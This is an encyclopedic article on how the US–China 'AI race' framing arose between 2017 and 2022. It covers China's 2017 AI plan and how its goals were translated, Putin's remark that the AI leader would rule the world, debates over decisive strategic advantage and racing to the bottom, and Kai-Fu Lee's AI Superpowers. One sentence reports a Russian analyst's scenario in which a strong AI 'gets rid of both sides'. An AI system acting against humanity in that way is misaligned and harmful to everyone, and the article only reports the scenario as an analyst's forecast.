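# The US–China "AI race" framing, 2017–2022: China's AI plan, Putin's remark, AI Superpowers and the US National Security Commission on AI

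## China's 2017 AI plan and how it was read abroad

Between 2017 and 2022, it became common in Washington to describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China. Much of this framing came from four sources: an AI plan that China's government released in July 2017; a remark by Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, that September; the investor Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers*; and the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in March 2021. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, traces American fears of losing such a race to the 2017 Chinese plan.

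An AI race, in this usage, is a contest between countries that one of them can win, whatever the prize. An arms race is narrower, a build-up of weapons in which each side reacts to the other. Speakers often conflate the two. The Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) includes a clip of the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, saying that his country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The host adds that the administration often uses talk of a race to justify more energy production and lighter regulation of AI companies.

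What a country could win in an AI race depends on what kind of technology AI is. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has its effects through use across the whole economy. Countries gain from it through diffusion, as it spreads into firms, sectors and public services, and the country that invented it may not gain the most. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Some of those who expect AGI soon also expect its first owner to hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough that it could permanently dominate all rivals. On this view, the race would end once someone built AGI, and whoever came second might never catch up.

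The board game Go did much to bring AI to public attention in China. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In May 2017, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, three games to none. Kai-Fu Lee later called this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

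The Go matches may not fully explain the plan. The government completed it on 8 July 2017, about six weeks after Ke Jie's defeat, which is little time to draft a document of that size. It had also issued an AI policy the year before, available in English from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. According to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence industry in China*, some analyses trace the Chinese focus on AI to the Lee Sedol match, while others stress American trade restrictions and the wish for technological self-sufficiency.

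### What the plan contains

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina, a translation project then at the think tank New America, soon published a full English translation, *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017).

The plan begins by describing AI as "a new focus of international competition" and says the major developed countries are already "trying to seize the initiative" with strategies of their own. It says China must therefore treat AI as a matter of national strategy and build a "first-mover advantage". The plan thus presents China as responding to other countries, though many American readers would treat it as the first move in the competition.

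A few paragraphs later, the plan ranks China second in the world for AI papers and patents, and first in recognizing speech and images. But it concedes a lack of major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, a gap in high-end chips, and a supply of top talent "far from meeting demand". Officials also acknowledged these weaknesses publicly at home. In *Artificial intelligence plan*, an explainer in the state-owned English-language newspaper China Daily, the vice-minister of science and technology, Li Meng, names much the same gaps.

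One of the plan's four basic principles is "market-dominant". Under it, companies choose the technical routes and lead on product standards, while the government plans, supports, regulates and writes the ethical rules. Public funding is likewise meant to attract venture capital and other private investment. Another principle favors state direction, invoking the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings". The plan does not explain how to resolve conflicts between the two principles.

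The plan's military passages are short and plain. Under the policy of civil-military integration, research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry are to talk regularly and pass technology in both directions. The plan calls for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defense equipment, and encourages civilian researchers to join defense projects.

The plan covers safety and ethics at greater length than many foreign summaries suggested. The State Council promised laws on civil and criminal liability, privacy and property; a code of conduct for AI product designers; and supervision of algorithms from design to use. Officials were to watch AI's effect on jobs first and on social ethics over the longer term. The aim throughout was "safe, reliable, and controllable" development, and control had a political side. In the passage on public services, the State Council praised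 AI's ability to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and called the technology irreplaceable for social stability.

The goals come in three steps:

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI industry | over 150 billion RMB | over 400 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB |
| Related industries | over 1 trillion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB |
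| Technical level | in step with the most advanced countries | some technologies and applications world-leading | world-leading overall |
| Law and ethics | first norms and rules in some areas | first laws; capacity to assess and control security risks | a more complete system |

At 6.9 yuan to the dollar, the 2030 target for the core industry is about 145 billion US dollars. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, cites estimates that American spending on data centers and computing will reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027 alone. The comparison is rough because one figure measures industry size and the other investment. The second row is perhaps more informative. By 2030 the related industries are to be ten times the size of the core, so the drafters expected most of the money to come from the use of AI in other businesses.

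The targets are hard to check because the State Council set totals for "core" and "related" industries without defining either. Counting only companies that sell AI software would give a very different figure from including every maker of cameras with face recognition, so an official total for 2020 or 2025 would not by itself show whether China had met its goal.

### One word in the 2030 goal

The plan's goal for 2030 was worded differently in different English-language sources. In DigiChina's translation, China is to be "the world's primary AI innovation center". China Daily has "one of the major artificial intelligence innovation centers globally". Zhang (2017), in *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence*, a report for the same newspaper on the day of the release, used only "an innovation center".

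The Chinese text, in the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), reads 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心, literally "become", "world", "main" or "major", "AI innovation center". Chinese has no articles and need not mark plurals, so the grammar does not show whether "the" or "a" is meant. The adjective 主要 (*zhǔyào*) does not settle the question either, because the plan uses it both for one-of-a-kind things and for members of a group. The passage on competition refers to 世界主要发达国家, which DigiChina translates as "the world's major developed countries", while the goal for 2025 refers to a single 主要动力, "the main driving force". China Daily's "one of" would usually be 之一 in Chinese, which does not appear in the sentence.

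The plan's goal for China is probably best translated as becoming "a major world center for AI innovation," which China and the United States could both be at once. Translating it as *the* primary center implies that China can succeed only by displacing the United States.

The plan is still ambitious in the milder translation. The same sentence calls for Chinese theory, technology and applications to reach world-leading levels overall, and a line below it has China occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology. In *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, vice-minister Wang Zhigang presented the plan as a major step toward making China "a global leader in science and technology". The text supports the view that China wanted to be among the leaders and would have been glad to lead, but it does not show that the State Council would have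 considered anything short of overtaking the United States a failure.

### A bid for supremacy or an industrial policy

Abroad, the stronger reading spread quickly. By February 2018 Triolo and Goodrich (2018) complained in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* of "numerous unfounded reports" that China had already surpassed the United States. Transformer recalls a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* in which the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS placed the country "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and compared the contest to the space race. It also relays a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".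 In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI put China's "plans" first in its list of things that should concern all Americans.

Elsa Kania, one of the plan's translators, made a more careful case for reading it as a bid for supremacy. In the third of three assessments in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), she argued that the Chinese leadership saw AI as a core part of international competition, and that a detailed agenda with substantial funding was more than rhetoric. She wrote that China might come to lead the world in AI, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process". She put particular weight on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which hoped to use civilian advances in a new style of warfare, but added that moving breakthroughs from one domain to another would not be straightforward.

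Rogier Creemers, of the Leiden Asia Centre, read the same text as a product of Chinese planning habits. He wrote that the plan lacked the single clear objective of the Moon landing and looked more like "a Santa's list of desiderata", with some phrases included only to keep rival ministries content. He thought it was a mistake to dismiss the plan as paperwork, because officials had spent political capital on it, but equally wrong to see it merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination". The leadership was focused on problems at home, such as the cost of health care in an aging country and traffic in its largest cities, and military modernization was one goal among several.

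Paul Triolo and Graham Webster argued in the remaining assessment that the plan stood to benefit the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and had tied AI to nearly every other program it ran. They doubted that the ministry's planners would play much of a leading role, since private companies held the data and could pay for the talent.

Later events mostly fit the industrial-policy reading. Triolo and Goodrich describe a government "riding a wave of private sector development" that had started without it. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had invested in AI well before July 2017. Shanghai, Tianjin, Chengdu and other cities issued their own plans, which largely echoed the national one and advertised local strengths. A development zone in Wuhan set up a fund of 200 million RMB a year. Beijing announced an AI industrial park in an outlying district, apparently without major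 resources. Triolo and Goodrich also recall earlier national pushes, for the "internet of things" in 2008 and big data in 2013, that had appeared to fade.

The industry ministry's three-year action plan, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018), turned the State Council's ambitions into product specifications. By 2020, face recognition was to be correct more than 90 percent of the time in complex scenes, translation between Chinese and English was to be more than 85 percent accurate, and smart televisions were to make up over 90 percent of the television market. The plan also included more significant items, such as chips for training neural networks, but it was a typical ministry plan for upgrading manufacturing.

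The military side is harder to judge from such documents. Three PLA organizations were part of the office that carried out the plan, according to Triolo and Goodrich. The civilian documents show that many officials and firms took the plan as an instruction to build and sell things, but they cannot show that the military aims were minor, because an army has little reason to publish its specifications. The two readings are compatible to that extent, since a government can want richer industries and a stronger army from the same technology.

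### The AI+ Initiative and the Five-Year Plan of 2026

If Beijing had set out in 2017 to win a race to AGI, its main later AI documents should have put more emphasis on AGI as it became a central topic in Washington.

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually known as AI+. It covers six fields, from science and industry to public governance, and its main targets are for adoption. Smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) are to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The document also calls for better models, more computing power and breakthroughs in chips, but it does not mention AGI.

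The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* disputes the inference most people draw from that omission. It argues that Beijing pursues frontier research and diffusion together, each supporting the other, and that AGI has been on the agenda since 2017. The 2017 plan does contain the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能. The term appears in a box of research topics, as the last item under the first of eight headings, which is weak evidence for calling general intelligence "a core research target". The agents and large models in the AI+ text are not AGI either, since they are products that companies already sell.

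Jamestown's local evidence is better. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city published measures on AGI that included "exploring new paths" toward it, and the province of Anhui had a three-year action plan for general AI. So parts of the Chinese state were funding research under the name "general AI" years before the term entered a national five-year plan.

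The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which guides policy to 2030, contains a clause on AGI. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, quotes the clause in Chinese and translates it as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is close to that used by Beijing's municipal government in 2023. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which is true only if the box in the 2017 plan is not counted.

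Experts disagree about whether the Chinese term means AGI. Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, translates it as "general-purpose" AI and takes it to mean broadly useful AI, whereas Americans mean humanlike intelligence. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET reject the distinction. In an interview with Mercy Kuo for *The Diplomat*, they said that the researcher Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term for the same concept as "AGI", and that their team had found the two used interchangeably across thousands of Chinese documents. They have the better evidence on what the term means, but it doesn't show that China and the US give AGI the same priority. Costigan's other observation is more relevant to that question: AGI gets one modest clause in the five-year plan and no mention in the government's work report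 for 2026, which sets tasks for the year.

The rest of the five-year plan is ambitious about AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in the same DigiChina collection, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan, and noted phrases such as "fierce international competition". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a pledge of "extraordinary measures" in support of global leadership. Yet Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese business magazine, finds the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers were doing so well. These readings differ partly because the plan gives AI much more attention than earlier Chinese plans did but is cautious compared with what American laboratories promise. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* reads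 the plan as mainly emphasizing broad deployment, with AI as a general-purpose technology.

China's leaders set out to compete for technological leadership, and said so in 2017 and again in 2026. There is much weaker evidence that they set out to race for AGI. In the Brookings podcast, Chan calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it takes AI very seriously without organizing its policy around a single breakthrough. His fellow guest David Edelman, a former White House official, agrees that "race" oversimplifies. But he thinks the idea is "more baked into the dynamic in China", where it carries a political and economic imperative, and that American politicians use it largely to justify policies after the fact.

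Some Chinese companies do say they are pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has described it as an aspiration. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, went further in September 2025, calling AGI "a certainty" and naming artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Transformer counters that the Chinese developer Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. It adds that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, as a state drive for AGI would require. The five-year plan does extend a national network for pooling computing power, but Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, in the DigiChina collection, explains it as a way to get more out of scarce chips by sending work to idle data centers. American export controls are one reason for the scarcity. A laboratory that cannot buy enough advanced chips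 will train smaller models whatever its founder hopes to build, so the gap in spending is better evidence of the constraints on Chinese firms than of their goals.

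## Putin's 2017 remark and the first arguments about an AI race

On 1 September 2017, six weeks after China released its plan, Russian President Vladimir Putin made a remark that became a slogan for the AI race. He was speaking at a careers event for schoolchildren in Yaroslavl, a city northeast of Moscow, on the first day of the Russian school year. The organizers billed the event as a national open lesson and expected more than a million pupils to watch online. They showed films about nuclear icebreakers, a space launch center and telemedicine, and Putin told the pupils to choose a profession early.

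The Kremlin's English transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), contains only Putin's opening remarks, which do not mention AI. In them he talked about competition, saying that some countries had far larger populations than Russia and much more effective technology, and that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He added that he meant competitors, not enemies.

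### The sentence and what surrounded it

English readers know Putin's remark on AI from news reports. The most common wording comes from the Russian state-funded broadcaster RT, which ran it under the headline *Whoever leads in AI will rule the world*. In RT's version, Putin called AI the future of all humankind and said it brought "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict". He then said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The Associated Press (2017) report on the lesson has "the one who becomes the leader". The two translations mean the same thing, whereas translations of the Chinese plan's goal for 2030 differ in meaning.

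The remark reads differently in context. Putin added that it would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", in the AP's translation. The news site GantNews reported that he wanted to keep a monopoly out of any particular "pair of hands". He promised that if Russia led in AI, it would share its know-how with the world as it already shared nuclear technology. That promise was limited, since Russia sells reactors abroad but keeps its weapons designs to itself. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that the side whose drones lost would have to surrender.

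In a report for Fortune, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, Meyer (2017) corrected "more excitable outlets" that had turned the remark into a Russian plan to take over the world. Meyer compared Putin's worry about monopoly with that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who feared that one project might get so far ahead that nobody could catch up. The defense site The War Zone noted in *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* that Putin had not been talking specifically about military AI, although his forecast about drones was clearly about war.

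Putin returned to the idea in May 2019. According to the state news agency TASS, he said that if someone could "have a monopoly" in AI, "they will rule the world". This is a narrower claim than his Yaroslavl remark about leading in AI, because a country can lead a field for decades without monopolizing it, as most leading countries do.

Musk replied within days of the lesson. Political Wire's *Putin Says Whoever Leads AI Will Rule the World* (2017) printed his reply directly under Putin's words: "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3." Putin had talked about what the winner would gain and Musk about what the contest might do to everyone, and most of the later argument about the race has been between those two concerns.

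Western writers focused mainly on Putin's claim that the leader in AI would rule the world. WIRED's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* opens with Putin giving students "tips on planetary domination". The opening quotes his statements that AI is the future and that its leader will rule the world, but omits his warning about threats, which came between them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz also began *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) with Putin. He included the warning but left out Putin's remark about a monopoly and his promise to share the technology. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* uses the claim about ruling the world in a short piece on rivalry between the United States and China. Putin did not mention that rivalry in any of these reports.

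### Russia did not become a leading AI power

Russia was an odd source for such a forecast because it had "little presence in mainstream AI research" at the time, according to Quartz's *Vladimir Putin sees global monopolies and drone wars within artificial intelligence*.

The government tried to catch up. In May 2019 Putin outlined a coming national strategy, and Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) highlighted his call for "technological sovereignty" and, more surprisingly, his concern for intellectual property and civil rights. Deputy prime minister Maksim Akimov estimated that the proposed federal AI project would cost around 90 billion rubles over six years, according to TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin*. That was about 1.3 billion dollars, a tenth of what Microsoft alone later invested in OpenAI.

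Putin signed the strategy that October. *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019) lists Russia's advantages as strong schooling in mathematics and physics, regular wins in student olympiads, and a place among the top ten countries for papers in physics, mathematics and chemistry. Its aim is for Russia to enter "into the group of world leaders", a more modest goal than the world rule Putin had linked to AI leadership in 2017. It also objects that a few leading participants in the global market are building barriers to keep others out and "gain lasting competitive advantages", and warns that Russia will fall behind economically and technologically if it lacks competitive AI.

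So Russian officials did hold a version of Putin's belief, but they expected other countries to lead. Putin was still warning about a Western monopoly several years later at a Moscow conference, as GZERO Media reported in *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"*. The same report cited a count of significant AI systems in which Russia had one and the United States had sixteen. The count is now old, but none of the leading models of December 2026 is Russian. In 2024 the education ministry rushed Putin's latest remarks on AI into the school timetable, including his statement that AI "is impossible to ban". Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new 'patriotic' lesson for high schoolers* (2024) relays the claim that the ministry had never before changed these lessons mid-semester to fit a presidential speech.

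In a 2018 paper for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, the Russian analyst Karelov named the United States and China as the leaders of the AI race. He listed China, the United States, India, Britain and France, but not Russia, as countries that had declared what he called "AI nationalism", meaning a national strategy that puts the country's own economic and military interests above international cooperation.

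Putin's claim was about whoever leads in AI, so Russia's record does not refute it. The record does mean that his remark carried no special authority as evidence, because he had no inside knowledge of a program that was about to take the lead.

### What a lead would have to bring

"Ruler of the world" could mean a richer country, a stronger army or permanent dominance over everyone else. These three readings depend on very different assumptions.

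A lead in AI would make a country lastingly richer than its rivals only if its companies could keep the profits from their inventions for longer than competitors need to copy them. Horowitz doubts that they can. He treats AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and points out that private companies with customers around the world do most of the inventing. Companies copy each other quickly when it is profitable, and researchers were publishing much of their work openly. Google had released its machine-learning software, TensorFlow, to the public in 2015. He therefore prefers to compare AI with the steel, chemical and electrical industries of the late nineteenth century, in which several countries competed at once, rather than with the two-country race to the Moon. The Russian strategy's complaint about market barriers is a fair objection to this, but it concerns companies,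 and a few firms can dominate the sale of AI while the larger gains from using it spread to other countries.

In Horowitz's theory of how armies adopt innovations, the first country to adopt one keeps its advantage longer if the innovation spreads slowly. An innovation spreads more slowly the more it costs and the more an army must reorganize to use it. Railroads spread fast in the nineteenth century because merchants wanted to ship goods, so no army could keep a railroad advantage for long. Stealth aircraft have spread slowly because they are expensive and complex and have no civilian use.

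The country that invents a military technology may not be the one that benefits from it. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and at first used its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, saw that a carrier could be a moving airfield. Horowitz thinks the United States runs the same risk with AI, since a leading military finds it hard to believe it needs to change.

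He does set out conditions under which moving first would pay:

- The most important military uses have no civilian counterpart. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed is his main example, and a rival would have to steal it or reinvent it.
- Civilian systems need so much protection against hacking and jamming, and so much work to fit them to other weapons, that few armies can adapt them.
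- Computing power costs so much that only the richest companies and countries can train advanced systems.

The cost condition looks much closer to being met now than in 2018, given how much American companies spend on data centers. But Horowitz also notes that a trained system needs far less computing power to run than it took to create. A rival who steals a finished model or downloads a published one avoids most of the expense. Even where the conditions hold, he expects the gap between the great powers and the rest to widen while the United States, China and Russia keep competing with each other.

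A decisive strategic advantage is the most demanding version of winning an AI race. The leader would have to be so far ahead that nobody could catch up, steal the technology or interfere before the lead turned into power. Horowitz left AGI outside the scope of his article but discussed it in one paragraph. He wrote that being first to AGI might "lock in economic or military leadership" and so give the competition an end point, but he thought this unlikely because he did not expect AGI to arrive as one discrete event or any country to get that far ahead. He expected narrow systems, built for one task, to matter most for two decades, but general-purpose language models were in wide use within about five years. Their early arrival does not imply lock-in, and several companies have built such models.

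Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle to dominance through AI, because a country that can destroy its rival's cities is hard to dominate even if its AI is weaker. Karelov reported that many in the military took seriously the idea that AI could tip nuclear deterrence in their favor, but he stressed that nobody had shown that it could. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, still considers it an open question whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power. In the second case, building AGI first would not make a country safe or dominant.

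### Racing as the danger

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave the first academic warning in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which they finished in November 2017, less than three months after the lesson in Yaroslavl. The paper shared the best paper award at a new conference on AI ethics. They warned that both the race and talk of one could increase the risk of conflict and encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance. This second danger is usually called a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their standards so as not to fall behind. They did not claim that the race was imaginary, as companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead. They also considered how researchers could respond and how the rush toward powerful AI could be described in ways that would encourage collaboration.

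Describing AI development as a race could do harm partly because governments cannot easily see how far their rivals have got. As Horowitz roughly points out, a shipyard building an aircraft carrier is visible from space, but progress in AI is hard to measure from outside, so countries assume the worst. He expects this pressure whether the technology spreads slowly, because countries fear a lead they cannot copy, or fast, because they feel they must hurry just to keep up. Karelov thought the race would sustain itself after a certain point, even if AI turned out to be a disappointment. He gave two possible endings, a great war or a strong AI that gets rid of both sides, and considered the war much more likely.

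In 2019 the defense analyst Paul Scharre argued that countries had more to fear from a rush to deploy unsafe systems than from falling behind. Horowitz's article contains a partial answer, because he expected soldiers to use AI only where it was at least as effective or reliable as what they already had. That is plausible for a drone that crews can test on a range, but much less reassuring for software that manages a battle, because its worst failures may appear only in a real war against an enemy who is trying to fool it. A commander deciding whether to trust such software may also believe that the enemy is already using its own.

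Horowitz also thought that comparing AI with the space race, though inexact, could help the United States if it got a slow bureaucracy moving. Others have used the race framing to argue against government action. In an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted by Transformer, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese "global dominance" the single greatest risk of AI. His argument depends on the strongest reading of Putin's sentence, because a brief or partial Chinese lead would not obviously outweigh every other risk.

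By 2026 critics were attacking that reading directly. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue that an AI race has no finish line and that knowledge leaks from whoever is ahead. If so, there is little reason to take reckless risks for a lead of a few months.

### Whether a small lead could compound

The best reply to the critics is that AI, unlike steel or electricity, may be able to help improve itself. If a laboratory's models speed up its research, the next models arrive sooner and speed it up again. A small lead might then become a large one before the knowledge spread. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, calls the contest "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China and says other countries can only choose whom to depend on.

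Yet a laboratory six months behind the leader stays six months behind if it goes through the same stages at the same pace, including the acceleration. The gap in capability widens, though. If half a year of progress used to make the leader's models twice as good by some measure, then at double the pace it makes them four times as good. That could matter a great deal in a crisis or a cyberattack. The delay itself would grow only if the follower were slower than the leader was at the same stage, perhaps for lack of chips. It would shrink if the follower could learn from the leader's papers, products or former employees, or steal its models.

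Even a growing lead would at first belong to a company rather than a country. An American company would have to keep its methods from Chinese laboratories to maintain its lead, and American firms and armed forces would still have to put its better models to use.

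## AI Superpowers and the dispute over who was ahead, 2018–2020

In *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018, Kai-Fu Lee argued that the United States would struggle to keep a lead in AI because the research behind it was already widely known. He thought that putting the research to use now mattered more, and that China would do this better. China's plan had already set the goal of leading the world in AI, and Putin had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Lee added a detailed explanation of why China might win.

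Born in Taiwan and trained at Carnegie Mellon University, Lee worked for Apple and Microsoft and then ran Google's business in China. In 2009 he founded Sinovation Ventures, a venture-capital firm investing in Chinese technology companies. He had therefore watched Chinese start-ups more closely than most people writing about them in English, but he also stood to gain if others believed in them. That is a reason to trust his account of how these companies worked more than his forecasts of how successful they would be.

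### The argument from implementation

The argument starts with deep learning, which trains large networks on examples until they pick out patterns and which, in Lee's view, had made most of the recent progress in AI possible. *The Four Waves of A.I* (Lee, 2018), an essay adapted from the book, called it the field's "only one true breakthrough in 60 years". Lee thought general AI would need dozens more breakthroughs, and he saw no known engineering path to it. He concluded that AI had passed from an era of discovery to an era of implementation, much as electricity had once people began to use it for lighting, cooking and trains.

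Implementation, Lee argued, rewards abundant data, determined entrepreneurs, competent engineers and a helpful government. He thought China was strong in all of these:

- **Data.** Lee conceded in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis* that Google probably had more users than the Chinese company Tencent. But Tencent's users shared a language and culture, and its app WeChat covered their messages, payments, taxi rides and meals.
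- **Entrepreneurs.** Chinese founders had survived years of copying, dirty tricks and very long hours. Lee thought this had made them better than Silicon Valley at turning a known method into a product.
- **Engineers.** "Young AI engineers will suffice" for most applications, he said in a talk covered in Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?*. China could train them in large numbers.
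- **Government.** Local officials competed to support start-ups. McGregor, in *James McGregor reviews Kai-Fu Lee’s forthcoming book, ‘AI Superpowers’*, quotes Lee's description of the system as "highly inefficient and extraordinarily effective".

Lee concluded that China would catch up with the United States and "probably surpass" it, as quoted by Shymanska (2019) in *Book Review of "AI Superpowers*. His timing varied. Chandler (2018), in *How China’s Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, understood the book to mean within a decade. Lee said it might take as little as two years in a talk announced in NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*, and at Stanford he said China was already taking the lead.

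The whole case depends on the claim about research. If there were another breakthrough, elite researchers would matter again, and the new methods might need something other than data on Chinese consumers.

### Four waves and a forecast for 2023

Lee divided AI into four overlapping waves. Internet AI learns from what people click and buy to recommend content and products. Business AI finds patterns in companies' existing records, such as which past loans went unpaid. Perception AI uses cameras, microphones and other sensors to recognize faces and speech. Autonomous AI combines the other three in machines that move and act, such as driverless cars and robots.

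The book scored the balance between the two countries in each wave and forecast how it would change in five years. The figures below list China's share first and come from *The Four Waves Of AI* (Brown, 2021), a summary by an American investor.

| Wave | 2018 | Forecast for five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | about even | 60–40 |
| Business AI | United States far ahead | 30–70 |
| Perception AI | 60–40 | 80–20 |
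| Autonomous AI | 10–90 | 50–50 |

Lee's forecasts, weighted equally, average 55–45 in China's favor, a narrower victory than his talks suggested. He expected the United States to keep a large lead in business AI. A score such as 60–40 is hard to interpret because a country's shares of users, sales and the best products can all differ. In *Review of AI Superpowers*, the economist Preston McAfee, who had worked at Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, recommended the book warmly but found it ironic that a writer so keen on data had made forecasts "with no data whatsoever behind them".

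In the second half of *AI Superpowers*, Lee predicted that within 15 years AI would be technically able to do 40 to 50 percent of American jobs, and he called this the real AI crisis. He wrote that treatment for advanced lymphoma had made him regret organizing his life around work. He wanted heavy taxes on those who gained most from AI, and a social contract that rewarded care and other socially useful activity. IEEE Spectrum called the book "something of a bait and switch" because it opens as a story about global dominance and then tells readers not to worry about who wins.

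Lee rejected the idea that one country's gain had to be the other's loss. "This is not a new Cold War," he wrote, as quoted in Plus' *AI Superpowers*, a review in a Hong Kong accountancy magazine. He admitted that "superpowers" in his title suggested conflict, but thought AI's real value lay in creating things. He was much gloomier about other countries, which he predicted would be "left to pick up the scraps" while American and Chinese companies took profits from around the world.

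Some of Lee's other arguments do follow the logic of a race. He told IEEE Spectrum that if the United States held back driverless trucks to protect drivers' jobs, China would test, improve and export them, and the United States would have to accept them anyway. Brown, summarizing the book three years later, wrote that it devoted a lot of time to the "AI arms race", so Lee's disclaimer seems to have had less influence than his title.

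### Who was ahead at the time

The most detailed comparison had appeared six months before *AI Superpowers*, in Ding's (2018) *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Ding built an index of national AI potential from four drivers. For each driver, he estimated a country's share of the world total, averaging where he had several measures, and then averaged the four results.

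| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | chip production; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment; start-up funding | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | average of the four | 17 | 33 |

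China scored about half as high as the United States on Ding's index. The Axios headline *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018) overstated this result, because Ding had measured what goes into AI, not how well the resulting systems worked. He called the index a first cut and cared more about the relative sizes of the scores than the exact numbers.

The index can be used to test Lee's belief that data mattered most. Ding found that data would have to count for more than four times as much as each other driver for the two countries to tie. (His figures give slightly more than five times.) This comparison may still overstate China's advantage in data, because counting phones within each country leaves out the foreign users from whom American companies also collect data. Lee had used the same measure in *AI in China*, a Eurasia Group white paper he helped write.

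The data behind China's score were also uncertain. One source put investment in Chinese AI companies at $2.6 billion and another at $9.6 billion. Ding used the lower figure, but the higher one would have raised China's score only to about 19.

The Center for Data Innovation's 2019 report *Who Is Winning the AI Race* found a smaller gap. Using weights the center chose itself, the report gave the United States 44.2 points out of 100, China 32.3 and the European Union 23.5. It put China ahead in data and AI adoption, and the United States ahead in talent, research, hardware and the development of AI companies. When the scores were adjusted for workforce size, China fell to third place with 17.5 points. The adjusted scores are a better measure of how intensively an economy works on AI than of national power, for which totals matter.

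Several figures supported the view that China was overtaking the United States. By 2014 China had passed the United States in AI patents and in articles on deep learning. By 2019 it had 219 of the world's top supercomputers, compared with 116 for the United States. The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* cited a forecast by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that China would soon lead in the most-cited half of AI papers and, a year later, in the most-cited tenth.

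According to the same article, five of every ten venture-capital dollars invested in AI in 2018 went to Chinese start-ups and four went to American ones. This appears to be the split for 2017, for which Ding had reported 48 percent and 38 percent. The Center for Data Innovation found that Chinese start-ups raised more than American ones in 2017 but not in 2016 or 2018, so Lee's side was relying on an unusual year.

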